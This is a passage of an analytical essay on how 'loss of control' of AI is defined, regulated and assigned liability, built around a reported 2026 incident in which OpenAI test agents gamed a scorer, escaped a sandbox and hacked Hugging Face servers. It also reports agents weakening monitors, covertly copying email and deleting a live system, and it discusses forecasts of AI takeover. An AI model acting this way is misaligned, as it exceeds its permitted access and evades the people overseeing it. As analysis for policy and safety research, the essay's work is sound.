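To find the boundaries, the researchers reviewed 130 works and picked out 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies had decided that a cyberattack on data became a national-level event at $1 billion, and $1.4 billion is that figure after inflation. They then placed each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100:

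position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 million scores 41, the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and extinction, put at $550 trillion, scores 100. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion and score 71, so none of them is a deviation, though the real incidents of 2026 almost certainly are. The literature has concentrated on disasters and offers little help in ranking the events that companies now have to deal with.

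Another weakness of the scale is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. They consider the two nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios and describe the graph as experimental. In the Hugging Face attack, however, severity and persistence differed. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited, but OpenAI needed more than a week to shut everything down. Grading the attack by cost alone would not capture how hard it was to stop.

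A grade based on harm also depends partly on luck. Booth notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have had much worse consequences. The same conduct by the agents might therefore be graded as a deviation in one setting and a national emergency in another.

### Active and passive loss

People can also lose control of AI without any system breaking a rule. The International AI Safety Report distinguishes active from passive loss of control. As Uuk and colleagues explain, active loss occurs when an AI system behaves in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. Passive loss occurs when people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors are doing the same, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

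Suppose a hospital adopts a program to schedule operations. It works well, so the staff gradually stop checking it. After a few years nobody can explain why it puts one patient ahead of another, and the hospital can't run without it. The hospital can no longer direct its schedule, even though the program has followed every instruction.

The early stages of this are already visible. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI. They found that as agents prove useful, operators review the agents' work less critically and gradually hand over authority without meaning to. This can happen with the abilities AI systems already have. They cite a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient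 solution. This caused a 13-hour outage, although in their view the agent was working as designed.

Casper and Mindermann report that AI companies increasingly use AI internally to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so staff may struggle to understand and verify their own oversight system.

The wording of a definition determines whether it covers passive loss. The EU and UN definitions concern what people are able to do, so they would apply to the hospital once its staff could no longer direct the program. The Hawley–Blumenthal list consists of things an AI system does, and SB 53's catastrophic risks include a model "evading" control, which the scheduling program never did. Uuk and colleagues also left passive loss out of their assessment, so their judgment that loss of control is "weakly plausible" does not apply to it.

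### Control as reaching one's goals

Chin and colleagues start from their broader idea of control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry.

They list four requirements for control. A person or group must be able to set and change goals. That person or group needs a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They also need requisite variety, Ashby's term for a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances. Finally, the goals of the people and machines they rely on must be sufficiently aligned with their own and with each other's.

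OpenAI met the first requirement throughout the summer of 2026 because it still chose which models to train and test, but it did not meet the others. Its control loop failed at the decision stage because the people who restarted the tests did not know about the message board, though some other staff did. About 1,200 agents were trying new tactics around the clock, more variety than a few on-call staff could match. The agents' goal of satisfying the scorer also conflicted with OpenAI's goal of measuring their ability.

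A later episode shows a different fault in the control loop, slow intervention. According to California's lawsuit, an agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. An engineer can use the four requirements to identify which of these faults to repair, but the term "loss of control" alone is too general for that.

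On this account, even a very simple AI system can cause people to lose control. If every supermarket in a region ordered food with the same forecasting program, and a faulty update made it order too little, people could lose control of their food supply for a week. The program would not be superintelligent, and the shops could switch it off at any time, although they would then have to order everything by hand.

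Chin and colleagues also distinguish levels of control. A company can lose control of one computer cluster and still control its business, and a country can lose its power grid for a day and still govern itself. This explains how people can reasonably disagree about whether an event was a loss of control, but it also makes the account hard to put into law. A storm or a strike could empty store shelves just as an AI failure could, so a regulator who wants reports about AI would have to specify how much an AI system must have contributed, as well as which level of control matters.

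### Does the Hugging Face attack count?

| Text | Does the attack count? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel's brief | Yes, by its wording | OpenAI could not reliably constrain the agents |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | OpenAI could not reliably direct its models |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, on the natural reading | The agents broke rules and went beyond the intended scope |
| International AI Safety Report | No | OpenAI regained control |
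| Singapore Consensus | No | OpenAI regained control |
| Shanghai statement | Probably not | The attack came nowhere near catastrophe |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | Nobody died or suffered an injury |
| China's framework | Unclear | The agents acquired outside resources, but the text sets no threshold |

Of the researchers' definitions, Uuk and colleagues' clearly covers the attack, because OpenAI could not reliably predict or steer its agents. Stix and colleagues would presumably class the attack as a deviation. It is less clear whether they would count a deviation as a loss of control, since they make it the lowest of their three degrees but don't use "loss of control" in its name. By Chin and colleagues' account, OpenAI lost control of part of its research systems and Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers, even though none of Hugging Face's own AI systems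 had disobeyed it. The official definitions mostly don't cover a victim's loss of control over its own systems.

The UN panel's definition of loss of control fits the attack, but the panel calls the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control, as if it hadn't happened yet. The panel may be reserving the term for something more severe. If so, its definition is missing a condition about severity.

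Ordinary usage has moved towards the broad definitions. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real-world case, but by November Stuart Russell was speaking of "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. Sceptics also use the phrase. It appears in the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), which looks for a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. This suggests that the phrase is becoming a neutral name for a kind of incident. That makes discussion easier, but it also means a headline about "loss of control" can refer to anything from an escaped test agent to the end of human government.

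### What the disagreement costs

A narrow definition leaves regulators uninformed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California passed SB 53 largely to gather evidence, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. But the best-documented AI incident so far, the Hugging Face attack, fell outside the law's reporting duty. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, and on the state's reading that summary need not include the attack. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so the reporting threshold matters beyond California. The paper recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

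The public depends on what companies choose to reveal about losses of control. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that the company had disclosed 27 such incidents when the state sued. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has tested the allegations, and the figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. Without an agreed definition of "loss of control", nobody can compare the number with another company's, and a developer that counts carefully looks worse because it records more incidents.

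Definitions that require control to be lost for good are also hard to use for reporting, because a developer in the middle of an emergency often cannot tell whether it will regain control. It would know it had something to report only once recovery was hopeless, when a report would be of little use.

A very broad definition, by contrast, covers too many minor incidents. Researchers at Transluce found agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in around 2 percent of real coding sessions. If a reporting law borrowed the Hawley–Blumenthal list, a developer whose agents ran a million sessions a day would have to send the government about 20,000 reports a day at that rate. Officials would probably miss the few that mattered. Stix and colleagues also worry that applying the term to minor faults would be "crying wolf" and may lead people to see loss of control as a remote and speculative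 threat.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the attack, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because this definition describes what an agent does, nobody would have to decide whether control was lost. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack, but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, which involved no other organisation. The takeover was arguably the more worrying event for anyone concerned about whether developers can control their models. OpenAI separately suggests stronger protection against models that get around internal security, but this would help only if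 it came with a duty to report.

Near misses are worth reporting too. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so there was no harm and perhaps no loss of control. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection. Other developers would want to know this because they train their models for the same purpose. OpenAI started a voluntary system for such disclosures in September, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. The UN panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

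California could set separate thresholds for the two purposes that a single threshold now serves. SB 53 already has a 15-day deadline for ordinary reports and a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. Legislators could extend the 15-day requirement to escapes and serious near misses that hurt nobody, and keep the 24-hour one for emergencies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, told Mission Local's readers after the attack that the narrower law was a mistake.

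Some precautions do not depend on a definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where an AI system works, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, a developer can disconnect a sandbox from the internet without first deciding what counts as an escape.

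## Does talk of losing control hide who is responsible?

"Loss of control" can describe something a company did or something a machine did. California used the phrase about a company when it sued OpenAI. Many commentators have instead described agents that escaped and went rogue, paying little attention to OpenAI's role. Some critics say the UN's scientific panel made the same mistake by leaving the people who built and ran the agents out of its account.

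### Misconduct or misalignment?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, dispute the panel's reading of the Hugging Face attack. They argue that nothing failed technically. In their account, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and did little to enforce its rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They say the panel presented corporate misconduct as a technical mystery that needs technical fixes. They would rely on liability law, which already exists and does not depend on contested forecasts of catastrophe.

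Part of their complaint is about wording. For example, the panel wrote that "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail". Artifactory is a program for distributing software inside a company. The panel's sentence leaves out that OpenAI had connected its supposedly isolated agents to the same server.

The panel had tried to prevent this criticism by explaining that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, without implying humanlike minds. It also said that the behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel did not keep to its own caveat when it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to help the group. They are right about that sentence, since the panel could have reported what the agents did and wrote without the word "willingly".

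Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing agent "civilizations", calling the shutdown of agents a form of death and comparing one agent to Philip II of Macedon. She thinks this grand storytelling distracts from the warning signs that OpenAI had spotted months earlier and failed to act on.

Tucker and colleagues overcorrect, though, when they treat the agents' messages as only plausible text. Investigators can use an agent's written reasoning to predict what it will do next without assuming it feels anything. OpenAI's monitor works this way, and the company thinks it would have given early warning of the attack.

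Negligence and misalignment can also both cause the same event. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was the neglect of basic cybersecurity, and the graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel as listing failures at OpenAI in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The attack needed both the shared server and agents inclined to misuse it. OpenAI found that one of its own training runs had reinforced probing for the scorer, so the misalignment is also part of the company's conduct.

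### A definition without developers

Salvaggio (2026) made a related complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, two months before the panel assessed the attack. He compared official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some degree of autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate" in 2024. In July 2026 the UN panel defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the omission into their policies.

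The OECD had a good reason to drop "human-defined". Training produces objectives that no person defined, so the term had become inaccurate, and a law that relied on it might not have covered the very systems people worry about. The OECD had no such reason to drop "designed", which is still true of every AI system.

But a definition does not determine who has which duties. The AI Act's definition also leaves out human-defined objectives, yet the Act places duties on the companies that provide AI systems. Salvaggio himself quotes the panel's statement in the same report that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions". His criticism of the wording is fair, and the panel could address it by adding a few words.

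### Who should pay?

Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, speaks of "accountability laundering". In Fortune (2026), she describes a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can all say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. OpenAI could hardly say this about the Hugging Face attack, because it had designed the agents, deployed them and set their tasks. The problem will matter more when a customer's agent does the damage.

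Even so, OpenAI's legal position is less clear than if its staff had carried out the attack. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person. This vicarious liability does not extend to AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons. Hugging Face would instead have to prove negligence, meaning that OpenAI or its staff failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage.

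Weil thought a negligence claim would be difficult, partly because nobody has established what counts as reasonable care with a frontier model, and partly because the developer holds the evidence. But he was writing in July, and the claim looks stronger now that OpenAI has since disclosed that staff found the message board in June and that nobody had been running the reasoning monitor on these tests.

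If legislators extended vicarious liability to AI agents, describing an AI system as having its own goals could affect whether its developer is liable. Employers are vicariously liable only for what their staff do in the course of the job. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. A developer would likewise be liable for an agent that broke the law to complete its task, but probably not for one that pursued a goal it had picked up in training. Weil puts the Hugging Face agents in the first group, because they were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had set them to get. The UN panel, however, wrote that they pursued a goal that developers "had not assigned". A court that accepted the panel's description might find that OpenAI was not liable under such a rule.

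So the critics' worry is justified under one possible law. Legislators can avoid the problem by choosing strict liability, under which people who blast with explosives or keep wild animals pay for the resulting harm however careful they were. Nobody would have to decide whose goal the agent was pursuing. Weil wants this rule for frontier AI development, as does Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the company using it might each be liable for all the damage, so neither could avoid compensating victims by blaming the other.

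Making AI companies liable in some form has unusually broad support. *深刻さを増すハッキング…AIの暴走で急浮上するオープンAIやアンソロピックの"法的責任"*, a report by the Japanese business publication Toyo Keizai, lists as supporters Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia; David Sacks, a White House adviser; and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Courts have issued few rulings on the question.

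DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprinted New York Times editorial, calls liability powerful but "an incomplete answer". One gap is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. Because the developer can lose at most $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would save society an average of $5 billion a year but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer has no financial reason to take it.

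Weil would require developers to carry insurance from the time they start using a model internally, because the attack came from a test and most AI rules apply only after release. For risks too large to insure, he suggests punitive damages in smaller cases, scaled to the disaster that the same conduct might have caused. If the developer in the example had one minor escape a year, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the $10 trillion disaster, a court could charge it $10 billion per escape, which would make the precaution well worth its cost.

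But the court would need to know the 1 in 1,000 figure, and the UN panel says there is no reliable estimate for the most extreme outcomes. Tucker and colleagues favour liability partly because it avoids the argument about catastrophe. It does avoid that argument in a case like a hacked server, but for the largest harms courts and insurers would have to use the same disputed forecasts.

### AI as normal technology

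In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the framing on different grounds. They expected AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and people to stay in control mainly through institutions and resilience. On this view, a model's character matters less than the safeguards around it, such as audits, limits on access and defences that work whoever the attacker is.

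The incidents of 2026 changed Kapoor and Narayanan's minds on some points. They now say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as cybersecurity.

They now argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that control is not a solved problem. By control they mean measures outside the model, such as sandboxes and monitors. They say that known measures would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will require new ones. They want money for research into control, for turning existing research into usable tools, and for organisational changes so that companies use them. They think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment.

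Kapoor and Narayanan still hold that dangerous behaviour will be noticed early. They point out that the agents' conduct became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and that the public reacted fiercely. This is reassuring, but it covers only the incidents that people noticed, and any that went unnoticed could not have counted against their view. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so later warnings may be harder to notice.

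An online reply, *AI is not normal technology*, calls the view that AI is merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but accepts that its proponents' policy conclusions may be correct. The two sides can evidently agree on much policy even if they disagree about what AI is.

More dismissive versions of the argument have held up poorly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) described AI models as tools that do nothing unless people tell them to, and judged the dangerous capabilities remote enough for policymakers to focus mostly on more urgent harms. A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being told to. However, the commentary's view that misalignment was real and deserved research has held up.

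### Who gains from the alarm?

AI companies may have their own reasons to talk about losing control. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* argues that a company preparing to sell shares benefits when people think its product is all-powerful, and that a slower pace suits companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres. These incentives are a reason to discount what executives say, but much less reason to discount the outside investigators or the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

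Alarm also does not have to protect the companies. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* calls for both fear and aggressive regulation in response to the summer's incidents.

The effect on competition is harder to dismiss. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) advises taking Anthropic's warning seriously but not using it as cover for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Safety rules can entrench large companies because smaller rivals have fewer sales over which to spread compliance costs. Legislators can limit this by exempting smaller firms from some duties, as California did with the heavier ones in SB 53.

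There is already evidence of the second danger, as the US and Chinese governments can each cite the other as a reason to do little. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that China's government rejects calls for a slowdown and sees the idea as an American bid for technological dominance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it some grounds for this view when he urged the US and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued that rushing into regulation would make the US lose the race to China.

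But the fear of losing control also comes from China. President Xi Jinping warned of it in June 2026. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that China's latest safety framework raises the possibility of AI development exceeding human control, and that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a security test. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter such risks, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to feel them. Thorbecke reasonably calls accelerating the wrong answer for both China and the United States.

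By December, Krasodomski was calling on Britain, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure global guardrails against loss of control, with the US and China taking part. Someone can therefore worry about how companies and governments use alarm about loss of control and still want an international agreement to guard against it.

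Another objection is that the framing assumes the outcome is good if humans keep control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. But he told Burg and Jekielek of The Epoch Times that even if companies kept control of superintelligent systems, there would be an unprecedented concentration of power in "a tiny group of people". In Chin and colleagues' terms, the public would have lost control to the companies. Kokotajlo said that nationalising the companies would not solve this, because it would move the power to the presidency. He would require the largest developers to slow down and turn their resources to medical research and serving customers.

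A perfectly obedient system is more useful to a would-be autocrat than an unreliable one, so progress on the control problem could increase the danger of someone using AI to seize power. The remedies are mostly political, such as courts, elections and outside oversight of AI companies. Who answers for an AI system therefore matters more as the system becomes easier to control.

### One chain of control

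Safety engineers use "loss of control" in a way that includes the people involved. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an approach called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an organisation and its machines as layers of controllers, each responsible for keeping the layer below within safe limits. An accident happens when those limits fail to hold, which can occur even when every part works as its designers intended.

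*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. A controller, which may be a person, a committee or a program, runs a control loop much like the one Chin and colleagues describe, with sensors, a picture of what it controls and a rule for deciding what to do. STPA, STAMP's method of analysis, begins with the losses people want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. Analysts then map who controls what, find which of a controller's actions or failures to act would be unsafe, and ask why they might occur.

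Whenever control is lost in this sense, some controller must have lost it. *Engineering a Safer World*, an online essay on Leveson's methods, advises analysts to "think up the chain", from a system to whatever is supposed to keep it safe. It treats loss of control more as an unfolding process than as a single decisive moment.

OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let the test continue after finding the message board shows how this works.

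| Link in the chain | What it should have done | What went wrong | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Keep every agent alone in its sandbox | Agents that cared about the scorer found a shared server and used it | Separate the servers; train agents to stop when a task is impossible |
| Operators | Stop a test that exceeds its limits | On-call staff knew of the board but advised against stopping | Pause by default unless staff can show that the alarm is false |
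| Company leaders | Make sure that warnings reach whoever decides | Leaders restarted the tests in July without knowing about the board | Put a named person in charge of every serious alert |
| Regulator | Check how companies manage internal risks | California required reports of lost control only after death or injury | Require reports of escapes and serious near misses |

The operators, the leaders and the regulator failed in different ways. The operators could see what the system was doing but had a bad rule for deciding how to respond. The leaders misunderstood the system, and the regulator had almost no way to observe it. Blaming "the model" would miss all three faults, while blaming "the company" would miss the regulator's and would not tell the company which part to fix.

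The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a paper by Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, that sets out a similar scheme for courts. Hilbert traces responsibility through five layers of human choice: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken afterwards. He argues that a developer who cannot predict every output is still responsible for known kinds of failure. If so, research on misalignment helps plaintiffs, because every published finding that training can produce reward hacking makes it harder for a developer to call the next case unforeseeable.

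The engineering view has limits. Barrett and colleagues analysed a simple arrangement and left systems with several AI agents for later work, whereas the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of them. Their framework does not address alignment or whether to train a more capable system at all. Ordinary components also do not try to evade inspection. The UN panel doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, and dividing up responsibilities within an organisation does not resolve that doubt.

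### Where the remedies conflict

People who see the Hugging Face attack as misconduct tend to favour liability, insurance, audits and clear authority to stop a test. Those who see it as misalignment tend to favour changes to training, better monitoring and limits on building more capable agents. A government can pursue most of these measures together, but some conflict with each other.

Blaming companies for incidents discourages them from being open about what happened. Weil points out that OpenAI's blog post documenting its decision to weaken the models' safeguards would help anyone who sued the company. A lawyer might advise the next company to write less and to keep outside investigators away. US aviation law deals with this problem by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of suits for damages. Legislators could protect AI incident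 reports in the same way and leave victims free to prove their case with other evidence. The protection would have to be narrow, or companies could keep evidence of misconduct out of court by putting it in a report.

Liability lets a developer proceed if it is willing to pay for the harm it causes, whereas a slowdown or a ban stops it beforehand. Liability is usually better for harm that money can repair, because the developer can look for the cheapest precaution. It is a poor defence against a permanent loss of control, because there might be no working court left to sue in.

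The conflict over open-weight models is the hardest to settle. Someone worried about concentrated power will want many developers and freely available models. But developers cannot recall such models, which removes the middle links from the chain of control. Kapoor and Narayanan note that neither alignment nor control protects against people who misuse AI deliberately. The remaining defense is to strengthen the likely targets, for example by repairing vulnerable software before attackers find it.

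## Why do some argue that it is already too late?

Courts, insurers and regulators usually take years to change how companies behave, and some researchers doubt that there is that much time. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that no one, not even the US president, could stop them any more than a private citizen could stop the US military.

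Christiano still thinks people can reduce the risk, and he devoted his third lecture to how. But the same facts can also support the conclusion that it is already too late.

### Too late for what?

It is too late to prevent all harm, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's servers. It is also too late to recall the open-weight models that people have downloaded. Closed models, which run only on computers that their developers control, are easier to withdraw. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that Anthropic had to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos models when the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them.

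The main disagreement is about whether it is too late to govern models that nobody has built yet. The relevant arguments concern the pace of research, the timing of evidence, the spread of models, rivalry between developers, and dependence on AI.

### Research that speeds itself up

The argument from pace has three premises. The first is that AI systems will soon do most of the research that produces better AI systems. The second is that this will speed up work on capability more than work on safety. The third is that developers will not slow down to let safety catch up.

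David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, made a version of this argument to the Guardian in January 2026. According to Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI*, he said it was not science fiction to expect machines to do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people within five years. He doubted that the science needed to make such systems reliable would arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He therefore recommended controlling the systems and limiting the damage they can do as the next best option.

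Some of the best public evidence on the first premise comes from OpenAI, one of the companies doing the automating. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will give them more of that work, which will raise the success rate even if the agents stay the same.

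The effect on the speed of research is also smaller than these percentages may suggest. If agents do a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes

1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. With *a* at 46 percent, that is about 1.9. Even this is generous, because the 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Christiano thinks developers could make ten years' progress in one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). By this formula, agents would have to take over at least 90 percent of the work. Experiments need chips as well, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that a shortage of computing power could matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

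People also still supply most of the main ideas, though this is changing. When OpenAI's pre-training researchers named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. One researcher told the company he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

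Christiano, who puts more weight on results, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that data from Anthropic and METR are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in the past 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's figures show a smaller increase. The company keeps its own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. On that version, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the pace had doubled from 14 to 28 halfway through the period since August 2025, the average would have been 21. An average of 16.4 would mean the doubling started less than three months before OpenAI published the figures.

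The two sets of data come from different companies, so both could be right. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's data. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a conclusion similar to Christiano's, but could not publish the results.

Christiano also said that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the whole previous decade. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he expects something similar in machine learning because the work resembles mathematics and, although it is messier and needs more computing power, attracts far more investment. He now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50 percent two months earlier.

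Whether safety will lag is harder to measure. OpenAI's researchers documented 77 percent more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, but that doesn't show what the extra effort achieved. Safety researchers can use the same agents as everyone else, but they have an extra difficulty because a model that has only learned what the grader rewards can score as well as a well-behaved one. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, but it is still working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

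The third premise is only partly right, because a developer can slow down quickly when it wants to. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. When the hacking ability of its Astra models raised new concerns, it cut the chips assigned to them by 59.2 percent in one week. But KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* (2026) points out that much of that computing power went to other models, so the cut did not necessarily slow the company's overall research.

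If AI development continues at its present pace, safety research may well fall behind. Christiano concludes that developers should probably slow down now. The pace of development would show that it is already too late only if nobody could slow down.

### Waiting for proof

Governments usually want evidence before they impose costs on an industry. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make important decisions well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to make them. At the launch of the panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026).

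Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that experts will not settle several basic disputes about AI until it is too late to change course. He wants a pause in AI development now. In an interview with Tom Reed, he acknowledged that companies' alignment plans might work. He worries that the evidence for them may not apply to stronger models, because all of it comes from models that are still weaker than people in important respects.

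A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to act without proof. Suppose there is a chance *p* that the present course leads to damage *D*, and that slowing down costs *C* and prevents the damage. If governments wait, clear evidence arrives in time with probability *q*. Slowing down now is cheaper on average when

C < p × (q × C + (1 − q) × D)

With *p* at 10 percent and *q* at 50 percent, slowing down is worthwhile if it costs less than about 5 percent of the damage. With *p* at 1 percent, the limit is about 0.5 percent, which is still a great deal of money if the damage is a global catastrophe. But if the evidence were certain to arrive in time, waiting would be cheaper however great the danger. The argument therefore depends heavily on *q*. For a faulty medicine, *q* is fairly high because regulators can see the first injuries and withdraw the drug, but Irving thinks *q* is low for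 superintelligence.

Some evidence has come in time to act on. The UN panel published its report on 1 July, and within two weeks OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack did limited damage and changed many people's minds. According to Common Dreams, Amodei wrote in September that a more capable swarm of agents with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, and he called for slower development.

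Irving could reply that the attack is evidence about agents that people could still stop. Christiano thinks a similar incident with far more capable agents could be hard to recover from. Mowshowitz suspects many people doubt this, and he lists milder ways it might end. For example, the agents might lose interest once they had their reward, or people might notice before the damage became permanent.

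In discussing the International AI Safety Report, One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* notes that acting early also has risks. The calculation also assumes that slowing down works, and if it works only half the time, governments should be willing to give up much less for it. The evidence dilemma is still a reason for governments to stop waiting, but it does not show that they have already waited too long.

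### What the forecasts are worth

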